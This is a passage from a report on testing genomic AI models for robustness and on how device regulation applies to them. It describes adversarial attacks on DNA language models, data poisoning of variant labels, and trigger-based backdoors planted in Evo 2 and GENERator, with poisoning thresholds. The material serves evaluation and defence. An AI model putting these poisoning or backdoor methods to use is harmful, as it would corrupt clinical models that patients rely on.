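Luo and colleagues' evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that generative models, which can write new DNA, are more vulnerable than models built for classification. GenomeOcean is the only model they class as generative, and they had fine-tuned it for classification like the others. The average success rate across the four attacks was 69.2% against GenomeOcean and 66.6% to 68.1% against the other four models, a gap of only one to three percentage points. HyenaDNA, which had the lowest average, also learned by predicting the next DNA letter.

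### Edits that change the correct answer

BertAttack and TextFooler were designed for English text. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, so it might change "dull" to "boring" in a negative film review. The review is still negative, so a model that now labels it positive is wrong.

DNA has no general equivalent of a synonym, so an attack that edits a sequence may also change its true label. For example, many promoters contain a short motif called the TATA box, which helps the cell's machinery attach. If an attack replaces the motif and the model stops calling the sequence a promoter, the model may be right, but GenoArmory still counts the attack as a success. Luo and colleagues report that the attacks often changed biologically important regions, which they take as a sign that the models have learned meaningful features. But edits in those regions are also the most likely to change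 the true label, so some of the 99% may be correct answers.

An attack can avoid this problem in DNA that codes for a protein. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness in Classification tasks using DNA Language Models*, Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2024) tested three DNA models with changes to single letters, changes to codons (groups of three letters that specify an amino acid) and back-translation. In back-translation, software translates the DNA into a protein and then writes a DNA sequence that codes for the same protein. One of their two tasks was to classify genes that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. A resistance gene would usually keep its class after back-translation because the protein is unchanged.

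In a workshop poster at the 2025 ICML conference, Yoo and colleagues also applied the attack to promoter detection. Cells do not translate promoters into protein, so back-translation may remove the motifs that make a sequence a promoter. The attack is therefore a doubtful test for this task, though a reasonable one for their other task.

### Two or three substitutions in 300 letters

A smaller experiment restricted the search to biologically plausible changes. Krishnan and Rangarajan built a prototype at a hackathon and described the finished work in a blog post, *Enhancing Genomic Foundation Model Robustness through Iterative Black-Box Adversarial Training* (2025). Their target was DNABERT-2 with a small added classifier that labels 300-letter sequences as promoters or non-promoters.

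The attack uses a genetic algorithm, which makes several altered copies of a sequence, scores each with the classifier, and keeps the most successful. It then combines and alters those copies again, repeating this for many rounds. It needs no access to the model's internals. Its rules favour swaps between A and G or between C and T, which are common in evolution, keep the overall share of G and C steady, and avoid disrupting known motifs.

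The attack succeeded on 20% to 50% of the sequences tested, often with only two or three substitutions. However, Krishnan and Rangarajan counted a large fall in the model's confidence as a success even if its answer stayed the same, so the share of answers that flipped may be lower. They also assumed that the edits left each promoter working, though they acknowledge that the rules do not prove this. They do not report how often two or three random edits under the same rules would have succeeded.

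The number of edits is small but not typical of a patient's DNA. On average, a 300-letter stretch of a person's DNA differs from the reference genome at about 0.5 places. Some stretches contain two or three variants, but most contain none.

With so few edits, a developer could check every possibility instead of searching. A sequence of 300 letters has 300 × 3 = 900 possible single substitutions and 403,650 possible pairs. Scoring them all would show whether any one or two substitutions change the answer for that sequence. Three substitutions allow about 120 million combinations, so a search becomes useful again.

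### Attacks on gene-expression data

In 2024, Skovorodnikov and Alkhzaimi introduced FIMBA, which was designed for tables of gene activity. Luo and colleagues describe its use on two public collections, one of tumour samples and one of cells from COVID-19 studies. The classifiers had to decide whether a sample in the first was malignant and whether a patient in the second had COVID-19.

The program first estimates how much each gene contributes to the prediction, using a method called SHAP. It then picks the most influential genes and moves their values towards those of a sample from another class:

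new value = old value + α × (target value − old value)

Suppose a gene has an activity of 10 in a tumour sample and 2 in a healthy one (invented figures). With α = 0.5, the attack changes the tumour's value to 6, halfway between the two. The attack alters as few genes as possible and does not need the model's gradients.

Changes of this size are easier to relate to real data than changes to an embedding, because measured gene activity varies with sample handling and laboratory procedure. The tester still has to check that the altered sample could exist, because many genes rise and fall together and a sample in which only one of them has changed might be impossible. FIMBA measures how well an attack is hidden with a metric from image processing, which compares the structure of the data before and after the attack. This metric does not test whether the altered sample is biologically consistent.

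FIMBA had the lowest success rate in GenoArmory, at 37.1%. Luo and colleagues suspect that limitations in its released code and in their own set-up caused this, so the figure may be a poor indicator of how well FIMBA works on gene-expression data.

### Training models to resist attacks

The most common defence is adversarial training. For every training example, the developer searches for the allowed change that causes the largest loss, and then adjusts the model to reduce that loss:

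training goal = lowest average of (largest loss within the allowed changes)

Luo and colleagues tested ordinary adversarial training, with examples from TextFooler, and two variants: FreeLB, which perturbs the embeddings during training, and ADFAR, which adds a step that detects suspicious inputs.

They define a defence's success as the relative recovery in accuracy, but the figures in their table measure something else. With no defence at all, Nucleotide Transformer has a defence success of 61.8% against PGD, which is exactly 100% minus the attack's success of 38.2%. The other undefended rows follow the same rule, apart from rounding. The figures make more sense as the share of the original accuracy that survives an attack. Averaged over the five models, they are:

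| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | FreeLB | ADFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertAttack | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| TextFooler | 5.3% | 37.1% | 33.3% | 49.8% |
| PGD | 60.9% | 75.6% | 77.0% | 69.9% |

Under PGD, ADFAR gained 9 points over no defence, so reading its 69.9% as recovered accuracy would greatly overestimate the benefit. Adversarial training, which used TextFooler examples, did much better against TextFooler than against BertAttack. Resistance to one attack is therefore little evidence of resistance to others.

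Luo and colleagues also released GenoAdv, a collection of adversarial examples from three attacks, and report a 34.71% improvement over training with TextFooler's examples alone. In their table, the average gain across the five models and three attacks is about half a percentage point. GenoAdv gave a worse result than TextFooler's examples in three of the fifteen comparisons, with the largest loss, 6.45 points, for the second version of Nucleotide Transformer under PGD.

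Rounding a model's internal numbers to 8 bits, which developers do to save memory, reduced TextFooler's success rate against DNABERT-2 from 92.4% to 19.9% but barely changed BertAttack's against Nucleotide Transformer (99.9% to 99.4%). Rounding may have made DNABERT-2 more stable, or it may only have disrupted the scores that guide TextFooler's search. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier defence, defensive distillation, that seemed to work until other researchers adapted the attack to it. A fair test of rounding would adapt TextFooler's search in the same way.

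Krishnan and Rangarajan defended their promoter classifier by adding 25 to 60 adversarial sequences per round, less than 0.2% of the training data, and retraining only the small classifier on top of DNABERT-2. Attack success rose at first and then fell, while accuracy on unchanged sequences stayed above 90%. They used the same kind of attack throughout, so the classifier's resistance to other kinds is untested.

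Adversarial training can teach a variant effect predictor to ignore damaging variants, a risk that does not arise with photographs. This happens if some of the adversarial edits really damage the protein and the developer trains the model to give the original answer anyway. The model would then perform better on adversarial tests while more pathogenic variants received BP4. The developer should therefore measure the model's response to label-changing edits before and after adversarial training, as in the HBB example.

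### Who could tamper with a clinical pipeline

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can access and what they want. Most of the experiments above assume an attacker with more access than an outsider would have.

| Point of entry | Who could reach it | Related experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's sample | The patient, couriers, laboratory staff | None |
| Sequence or gene-activity files | Staff, or an intruder who can change files | GenoArmory, FIMBA, the DNABERT-2 test |
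| Model or scoring software | The vendor, or someone who can alter an update | *SafeGenes*, SAGE |
| Public training data and labels | People who submit data to the databases | Data poisoning |

A patient cannot edit the DNA in a blood sample to mislead a particular model. Someone who wanted a false result could submit another person's blood, which requires no knowledge of the model.

An intruder with access to the laboratory's files has simpler options than an adversarial change. The intruder could delete a pathogenic variant from the list, which hides it from every predictor, or edit the final report, which bypasses the models. An adversarial change would be attractive mainly if it were harder to notice. Adding a soft prompt would require modifying the scoring software, and an intruder who could do that could make it return any score.

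Many laboratories look up missense predictor scores in a published table that covers every possible change. An attacker who cannot alter that table has no input to manipulate. The laboratory can detect an altered copy by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file, with the one the developer published. Models that calculate a new score from each patient's sequence also need their inputs protected.

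Public databases are easier for outsiders to reach. In the preprint *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) tested data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on the output of Evo 2 to recognise damaging BRCA1 variants, and falsified the labels for variants in one part of the protein, the BRCT domain. The AUC for BRCA1 fell from 0.849 to 0.415, worse than guessing, though performance in another part, the RING domain, stayed largely intact.

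A test with correct labels for each domain would reveal this failure, but the classifier could appear accurate if the laboratory took its test labels from the same corrupted source. ClinVar offers limited protection because most of its variants have only one submitter, so there is no second classification to check a false one against.

Koilakos and colleagues also installed backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a chosen trigger sequence. They inserted the trigger, followed by a fixed stretch of meaningless DNA, into part of the training data for a small version of Evo 2 and for another DNA model, GENERator. Both models later generated the meaningless DNA after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally. In another experiment, they installed a backdoor using noncoding variants from ClinVar, poisoning up to 10% of the relevant sites.

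In the first of these attacks, no backdoor worked until about 0.35% of the training data was poisoned, and the reliable ones needed up to 1%. For a training set of a trillion DNA letters, 0.35% is 3.5 billion, slightly more than a whole human genome, and submitting that much false DNA unnoticed would be difficult. But the amount needed might not grow with the size of the training set. Koilakos and colleagues cite work on language models in which 250 poisoned documents were enough, whatever the size of the model or its training set.

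A backdoor can also affect people the attacker did not mean to target. When one letter of the trigger changed, the backdoors still worked in 26% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and trigger. An ordinary variant in a patient's DNA could therefore create a near-match that activates the backdoor. The preprint recommends recording where training data came from and checking that nobody has altered it. A laboratory that buys a finished model has to ask the vendor for those records.

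### Worst-case search without an attacker

Searching for a model's failures can be useful even if no one wants to harm the laboratory, because random tests easily miss rare ones. Suppose 9 of the 900 possible single substitutions in a 300-letter sequence would make a model give a wrong answer. A tester who tries 20 at random has about an 82% chance of missing all nine. Testing all 900 finds them, and the tester can then check which of them occur in people.

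Duan and Zhang found the limit of what GearNet can withstand by searching for the most harmful change of a given size to its protein network, though they assumed no attacker. A developer who knows this limit can compare it with the errors expected in real files and have the software refuse inputs that are too uncertain. Testing with random damage alone would overestimate the limit, since most random changes are less harmful than the worst one.

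The laboratory with the cardiac panel could run a search that uses only realistic proteins. Suppose one of its genes has ten missense variants that are common in healthy people. A copy of the gene can carry any combination of them, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible backgrounds. The laboratory would need a model that calculates scores from the full protein sequence. It would score each test variant in every background and record whether the evidence code ever changes.

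In a hypothetical result, 30 of 200 test variants change code in at least one background (the set of other variants in the protein), but only 4 do so in a background recorded in a population database. Those 4 need attention before clinical use, because patients could already carry the combinations. The other 26 show that the model is sensitive to background, so the laboratory should test rarer backgrounds as databases grow. It should also score the variants in randomly chosen backgrounds, a control that *SafeGenes* lacked. Before the laboratory counts a changed code as an error, an expert has to consider whether the other variants in the protein could really alter the effect of the tested variant.

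## How this compares with safety testing of medical devices

A laboratory that runs all these tests still has to decide how bad a result can be before it stops using the model. Manufacturers of medical devices face the same decision, and for many devices an international standard sets the limit. The home blood glucose meter is a useful comparison because, like a variant effect predictor, it produces a number that somebody acts on.

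### How a manufacturer analyses risk

Safety testing of a medical device starts from its intended use, a statement of what the device measures, in whom and for what purpose. A glucose meter for adults who adjust their own insulin needs different evidence from one for newborns in intensive care.

The manufacturer then analyses the hazards under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. The probability has two parts:

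probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that a dangerous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that the situation leads to harm. As an example with invented figures, suppose one glucose meter reading in 100,000 is so high that the user would inject far too much insulin, and one in ten of those readings leads to an injury. The probability of harm is then one in a million per reading. A million users who each test four times a day take 1.46 billion readings a year, so the manufacturer should expect about 1,460 injuries a year.

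Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer has to write its own criteria for acceptable risk before the analysis, so the standard doesn't determine whether 1,460 injuries are acceptable. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer first looks for a safer design, then for protective measures, such as a meter that rejects a damaged test strip, and only then relies on warnings. It also has to verify that each of these controls works.

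### A test with a fixed limit

Numerical limits usually come from standards for one type of device. For home glucose meters, this is ISO 15197. In the main accuracy test of its 2013 edition, the manufacturer takes blood from at least 100 people and measures each sample twice with strips from each of three production batches, which gives 600 readings. A laboratory method supplies the true values. In each batch, at least 95% of the readings must stay within these limits:

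| True glucose | Permitted error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 mg/dL | 15 mg/dL | A true value of 60 must read between 45 and 75 |
| 100 mg/dL or more | 15% | A true value of 200 must read between 170 and 230 |

A batch of 200 readings can have up to ten outside the limits. The standard also sets the mix of glucose levels, so a manufacturer cannot pass by testing mostly ordinary samples. In addition, 99% of readings must fall in the two safest zones of a chart based on physicians' ratings of how dangerous different errors would be.

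ISO 15197 also includes a stress test for haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, which can distort a glucose reading. The tester varies the haematocrit while keeping the glucose level the same. Within the manufacturer's claimed haematocrit range, the reading may shift by at most 10 mg/dL, or 10% at higher glucose levels. The transcript test for the cardiac panel has the same design, but its 1% limit is hypothetical.

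A fixed limit does not guarantee that devices on sale will meet it. Klonoff and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of the Accuracy of 18 Marketed Blood Glucose Monitors*, bought meters already on sale in the United States and tested them in three studies against limits like those in the table. Only 6 of the 18 passed all three. But because the limit was shared, anyone running the test could easily recognise a failure.

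### Software, clinical evidence and surveillance

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The 2006 original and its 2015 amendment sort software into three classes by the worst injury a failure could contribute to: no injury, a non-serious injury, or a serious injury or death. When classifying software, the manufacturer assumes that it will fail. The higher classes require more documentation and testing, from single units of code up to the complete system. After a change, the manufacturer works out what the change could affect and repeats the relevant tests.

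These checks suit some parts of a genomic pipeline well. For example, line 6 of the cardiac specification, which compares two annotation programs, is ordinary software verification. But verification can only show that a program runs a neural network correctly, not that a suspicious score means disease.

The clinical evidence required for a diagnostic test includes analytical validity (whether the test measures the variant correctly) and clinical validity (whether the result indicates disease). A variant caller mainly affects analytical validity, while a missense predictor affects clinical validity.

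Manufacturers collect complaints and report serious incidents after their devices go on sale. In the United States, they generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. Such reporting works better for a glucose meter, whose errors can make someone ill within hours, than for a missense predictor. A patient whose variant was wrongly dismissed may stay well for years, and the family may never connect a later death with the predictor's score.

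### What the FDA asks of AI devices

The FDA's public list included more than 1,250 authorised AI-enabled devices in July 2025, up from 950 in August 2024, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). Most use predictive rather than generative models.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), published on 7 January 2025, sets out what the agency wants to see from manufacturers of AI-enabled devices. It was still a draft on 2 October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made finalising it a top priority for the coming 12 months. The guidance had been in the second tier of the FDA's list for the previous fiscal year. Even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations, so manufacturers may use other methods that meet the law.

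In the FDA's draft, manufacturers are to submit a risk management file that follows ISO 14971 and a companion document on machine learning, AAMI CR34971. The analysis should cover hazards in both normal and fault conditions, including errors by users. Many of the other recommendations correspond to tests that genomic researchers already run:

| FDA recommendation | Genomic equivalent |
|---|---|
| Keep test data away from the model's developers | A blind challenge such as CAGI |
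| Report results by patient group, clinical site and equipment, with confidence intervals | Separate results by ancestry and sequencing machine |
| Process test data only as the finished device would | Raw patient files instead of cleaned benchmark files |
| Explain how thresholds and calibration were set | The likelihood ratios behind PP3 and BP4 |
| Describe the uncertainty in the reference standard | Variants whose ClinVar label may depend on a prediction |
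| Identify the data used to pretrain a model | The protein or DNA sequences used to pretrain a foundation model |

The device guidance fits genomic AI less well on the independence of test data. The FDA advises that test data should generally come from sites that did not supply the training data, and gives at least three geographically diverse US sites as an example of what may be enough. For X-ray images, a new hospital usually means new patients and scanners. For a missense predictor, hospitals in Boston, Houston and Seattle could all supply BRCA1 variants that were already in the model's ClinVar training data. The test would follow the advice on sites but still have both types of circularity. The FDA does warn about data leakage, so a manufacturer should separate variants and genes, as well as hospitals, between the training and test data.

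The draft also covers security. The AI threats it names include data poisoning and model evasion (adversarial inputs), according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* (2025). The BRCA1 experiment with falsified labels and the promoter attacks on DNABERT-2 are research examples of these threats.

In its draft guidance, the FDA wants manufacturers to fix performance criteria in advance, but it lets them choose the numerical thresholds, which they must justify for the intended use. This approach is closer to ISO 14971, under which manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, than to ISO 15197, which specifies accuracy limits for blood glucose meters.

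### Approving a change before it happens

A conventional device may keep the same design for years, while a developer may want to retrain a predictor whenever ClinVar grows. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device so that the FDA can approve specified changes in advance. Later changes that stay within the plan need no new submission.

FDA staff accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency issued its final guidance on them in December 2024, as Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices* notes. A plan has three parts, illustrated here for an imaginary missense predictor sold as a device:

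| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Yearly retraining on new ClinVar variants, with the same model design and intended use |
| Protocol for making and testing them | Tests on variants classified after the new data cutoff, by gene and ancestry, and a new calibration |
| Assessment of their effects | Variants in weakly covered genes may change evidence code, so the manufacturer tells laboratories which ones did |

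The protocol must also specify what happens when a new version fails. Suppose the plan requires the likelihood ratio for PP3 to stay above 2.406 in every gene where the old version exceeded that value, and with the new version it falls to 1.8 in one of those genes. The manufacturer could keep the old version on the market or retrain the model and test again. Relaxing the limit after seeing the result would fall outside the plan.

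Such a plan is a natural place for robustness tests, because each retrained version of a model must be tested again. The plan also has to protect the test data by providing new hidden variants, because a developer who reuses the same ones every year will gradually learn which versions of the model do well on them.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. Covington expected formal policy to take months or years. The priorities that Taylor reported in October include a nonbinding goal of drafting guidance on generative AI within 12 months.

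The paper covers devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or function, according to the National Law Review. A language model that ranks diagnoses from case notes would fit that description if it counted as a device. REVEL would not, because it generates no new content and gives the same score for the same input. Evo 2 is harder to classify because it can generate new DNA sequences, but variant scoring uses only the probabilities it assigns.

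The FDA proposes to judge risk along two axes. One is the function's activity, for which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions. The examples below are genomic and do not come from the FDA:

| Position | Genomic example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Shows a variant's score |
| Gives information that directs action | Urges the doctor to order a heart scan |
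| Acts under a professional's supervision | Classifies the variant, and an analyst signs the report |
| Acts on its own | Sends the classification straight to the patient |

The other axis is the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. A program that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank lower than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. Crowell & Moring also report that the agency may place in vitro diagnostic functions, which analyse samples such as blood, higher on the harm axis because users often cannot check the output. Genomic AI raises the same concern, since nobody can tell from a protein sequence whether a score of 0.9 is wrong, whereas an analyst can look at an X-ray and disagree with the software.

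*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), a regulatory specialist's analysis, compares the two axes with probability and severity in ISO 14971. The match is only partial because the activity axis reflects how likely somebody is to catch an error before it causes harm, but not how often the model errs, which a manufacturer can learn only by testing.

### Benchmarking, then clinical confirmation

For devices that accept open-ended text, the FDA suggests a "competency assessment" modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. It reasons that a manufacturer cannot test every possible input, just as a medical school cannot test a student on every possible patient.

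The first stage is benchmarking without patients. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements from the FDA paper, and a manufacturer would choose those relevant to its device. Three correspond closely to tests described earlier. The robustness and reproducibility element covers repeated runs, paraphrases and changes in the order of the input. Subgroup performance includes differences between demographic groups and dialects. Under calibration, false confidence counts as a safety failure. The rewording test for models that rank genes would fit the robustness element with little change.

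The second stage is clinical confirmation, for which Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists five approaches in order of increasing rigour:

| Approach | What happens |
|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The manufacturer runs the device on real inputs from past patients |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during care, but staff do not see its output |
| Standardised interactions | Trained actors play patients |
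| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the device's output on real cases |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial |

Shadow deployment would suit a model that ranks variants. A laboratory could analyse its cases as usual, store the model's rankings without looking at them, and later count how often the model had ranked the variant behind the diagnosis too low for anyone to have reviewed it. This would measure performance on the laboratory's own patients without affecting their care. It would provide little information about variants that neither the analysts nor the model had picked out.

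The manufacturer would have to test the device as users receive it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that good results for the foundation model alone are unlikely to be enough, because prompts, safeguards and the user interface also affect performance. The manufacturer would also need to detect when the developer changes the foundation model. A genomic example is laboratory software that reports calibrated AlphaGenome predictions. Google DeepMind's benchmark results would not validate the software vendor's calibration, and a new version of AlphaGenome could make that calibration inaccurate.

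How well genomic AI must perform before clinical use remains an open question. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) reports the FDA's idea of comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". This could work for a model that ranks diagnoses, since clinical geneticists do the same task. A model that predicts from a protein sequence alone whether a missense variant is harmful would need another standard, because no clinician does that.

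Lenz objects that the FDA discusses risk and assessment without explaining how manufacturers should derive acceptance criteria for devices with variable outputs. Covington adds that the FDA doesn't say how much evidence each part of the risk grid would require. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the grid's two axes but asks the agency to refine them.

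### Article 15 of the European AI Act

The European Union has gone further by making robustness a legal requirement. Under Article 15 of its AI Act, a high-risk AI system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act defines robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers can use backup systems to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its training. The article's cybersecurity provisions require measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and adversarial examples. For genomic AI, changing the sequencing depth would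 test resilience to errors and inconsistencies, while falsifying ClinVar labels would test resistance to data poisoning.

The Act gives no numbers. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and technical standards are meant to supply the detail.

A medical device counts as high-risk under the Act if it is an AI system or contains one as a safety component, and if the EU device regulations require an outside body to assess it. Member states appoint these outside bodies, called notified bodies, to check products before sale. The notified body checks the AI requirements during the device assessment, so the manufacturer doesn't need a second approval. The manufacturer can also keep one set of technical documents for both laws.

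These duties do not yet apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

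Delays to the technical standards were a main reason for the postponement. Until August 2028, manufacturers have to rely on the device regulations, which already require repeatable and reliable software but don't mention adversarial examples. In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving the device regulations to another part of the Act, where requirements such as Article 15 would no longer apply to devices directly.

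### The two kinds of testing side by side

The table compares the glucose meter with a missense predictor.

| | Glucose meter | Missense predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazards | Engineers can list most causes of a wrong reading, such as damaged strips or unusual haematocrit | Testers know some causes, such as sparse data for a gene, but each retrained copy may fail in its own way |
| Input range | Any glucose level within the stated range, and a laboratory method can check each sample | A finite list of variants, but most have no reliable label |
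| Pass limits | ISO 15197 sets them | ClinGen sets likelihood ratios for evidence codes, but nobody has set limits for losses under stress |
| Independence of the tester | The manufacturer usually tests, and a regulator or notified body reviews the results | Developers usually test, and academic groups and blind challenges check some tools |
| Repeat testing after changes | The manufacturer repeats the tests that the change could affect | Retraining can affect every score, so the tester has to repeat them all and recalibrate |

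The main difference is the range of inputs. AlphaMissense's developers scored all of the roughly 71 million possible missense variants in human proteins, whereas a laboratory testing a glucose meter cannot test every possible blood sample. But the laboratory can measure the true glucose level of any sample it chooses. For most of the 71 million variants, no method can yet establish the correct classification, so a tester has to infer the model's error rate on them from the few that experts have classified.

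Testing a variant caller is more like testing a glucose meter, whose readings are checked against a laboratory method. The Genome in a Bottle samples provide a similar reference, so a standards body could set a minimum F1 score for each kind of region and sequencing depth. That minimum would apply only to the benchmark's genomes and the regions where its reference calls are reliable.

A test's independence depends partly on who holds the answers, and in the precisionFDA challenge the organisers held them. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA is asking whether qualified third parties could keep hidden test sets and run parts of the competency assessment. A hidden set of missense variants would become less useful as laboratories published the same variants in ClinVar, so its keeper would have to replace them regularly.

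### Robustness tests as part of risk control

Robustness tests already fit into the ISO 14971 process, where they help estimate how often a dangerous situation arises and check whether a risk control works. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a review, proposes a framework for evaluating diagnostic AI that includes robustness to small, plausible changes, calibration, and validation that prevents leakage. It also matches the parts of the framework to clauses of international standards.

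The cardiac panel shows how a test result enters the risk analysis. Suppose the laboratory tests 10,000 patients a year, and 2% of them carry a pathogenic missense variant. The predictor wrongly gives BP4 to 5% of those variants, and in one case in five, that point decides the classification as likely benign (invented figures):

missed patients per year = 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 2

An ordinary accuracy test could supply the 5% miss rate. If a stress test finds that the rate is 20% for variants that make a protein overactive, a laboratory whose patients mostly had such variants would miss 8 patients a year instead of 2. The severity of each miss is the same in both cases, since a missed patient could die of an abnormal heart rhythm.

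The laboratory can then choose a control in the order ISO 14971 prescribes. It could use a predictor designed to detect overactive proteins, have the software withhold BP4 in the affected genes, or add a warning to the report. Line 8 of the specification, which requires the software to refuse inputs outside its scope, tests a protective measure like the second. Withholding BP4 would leave more variants uncertain, so the laboratory must also record this in the risk file.

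### Where no agreed limit exists

Some limits for genomic models have professional backing, such as ClinGen's likelihood ratios for evidence codes. There is no comparable agreement on how large a gap between ancestry groups is acceptable, what share of variants may change evidence code on a second transcript, or how much accuracy a model may lose under an adversarial search.

A limit could be derived from harm, as the glucose chart was. If the laboratory in the example decided to accept at most one missed patient a year from this cause, the calculation would run backwards:

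highest acceptable BP4 error rate = 1 ÷ (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.20) = 2.5%

The limit depends on the laboratory's patients and on how much other evidence the laboratory usually has. A laboratory with twice as many patients would need a limit of 1.25% to meet the same target, unless the target were set per patient. Somebody also has to decide whether one missed patient a year is acceptable, and no professional body has done so for these tools.

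Even an agreed limit would be hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in one gene is below 2.5%, the laboratory would need at least 119 pathogenic variants from that gene, none of which received BP4. A glucose meter manufacturer that needs more data can recruit more volunteers, but a laboratory has to wait for more patients with pathogenic variants in the gene to come forward and for experts to classify those variants.

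## Which rules reach a genomic model in a diagnostic laboratory

A laboratory can use a missense predictor for patients even if no regulator has reviewed it. The developers publish the scores as a research tool and make no medical claim for them. The laboratory downloads the scores and uses them in a laboratory-developed test, a diagnostic test that it designs and runs itself and does not sell as a kit. A specialist counts the score as one piece of evidence among several and signs the report.

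This arrangement leaves the laboratory to judge the predictor's accuracy. It works well when other evidence can correct a wrong score, but for the infant's CYP1B1 variant, the prediction supplied the deciding point.

### The 2025 ruling on laboratory-developed tests

For decades the FDA maintained that it could regulate laboratory-developed tests as medical devices, but it mostly chose not to, a policy known as enforcement discretion. In May 2024 the agency issued a rule to end that policy in stages over four years. Laboratories would first have had to report harmful errors, and new tests would later have needed FDA review, but the agency planned to exempt most tests already in use from that review.

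On 31 March 2025, weeks before the first deadline, Judge Sean Jordan of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas struck down the FDA's entire rule on laboratory-developed tests. According to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025), he held that the FDA has no statutory authority to regulate these tests as devices. He cited *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading. He treated laboratory testing as a professional service, whereas device law covers physical products.

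The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), which co-wrote the rules for classifying variants, filed one of the two lawsuits. AABB, a professional body for blood banking, also opposed the FDA rule, arguing that it could burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and harm patient care (*FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule*, 2025).

The FDA did not appeal. On 19 September 2025, it restored the old definition of in vitro diagnostic products (*Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur*, 2025) by removing the words "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" (Gonzalez, *Ten Words We Won’t Miss*, 2025).

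The court held that the FDA lacks the power to regulate laboratory-developed tests as medical devices, so the agency has no enforcement discretion to exercise over them. CLP's *FDA Withdraws Final Rule Regulating Lab Developed Tests Medical Devices*, a trade-press report, nevertheless calls the result a return to enforcement discretion. Epstein Becker Green's *The LDT Final Rule Bites the Dust* notes that the court also sent the matter back to the agency for further consideration. Under either reading, a laboratory can now offer such a test without FDA review.

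After the ruling, device law still applies to companies that sell sequencing machines, kits or diagnostic software. Some states also have their own rules. New York, for example, reviews many laboratory-developed tests before laboratories may use them on samples from the state.

### What a laboratory has to validate under CLIA and CAP

American laboratories that test patients need a certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The federal agency that runs Medicare administers this law. Its regulations distinguish between a test that the FDA has cleared or approved, used unchanged, and a test that the laboratory developed or modified. For the first kind, the laboratory verifies the manufacturer's figures. For the second, it has to establish them itself, and the list is longer:

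| Property | Example in sequencing | FDA-cleared test, unchanged | Laboratory-developed or modified test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Calls match the known variants in a reference sample | Verify | Establish |
| Precision | The same sample gives the same calls on different days | Verify | Establish |
| Reportable range | The regions and types of variant that the laboratory can report | Verify | Establish |
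| Reference intervals | The results expected in healthy people | Verify | Establish |
| Analytical sensitivity | Share of real variants that the test finds | No separate study | Establish |
| Analytical specificity | Few false calls, even with interfering substances in the sample | No separate study | Establish |

The regulation sets no minimum accuracy for sequencing and no minimum number of samples. The number tested limits how high a sensitivity a laboratory can demonstrate. If a laboratory tests 59 known variants and finds them all, it can be 95% confident that it finds more than 95% of such variants, because a test with exactly 95% sensitivity would find all 59 only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). To show a sensitivity above 99% with the same confidence, it would need to test 299 variants and find them all.

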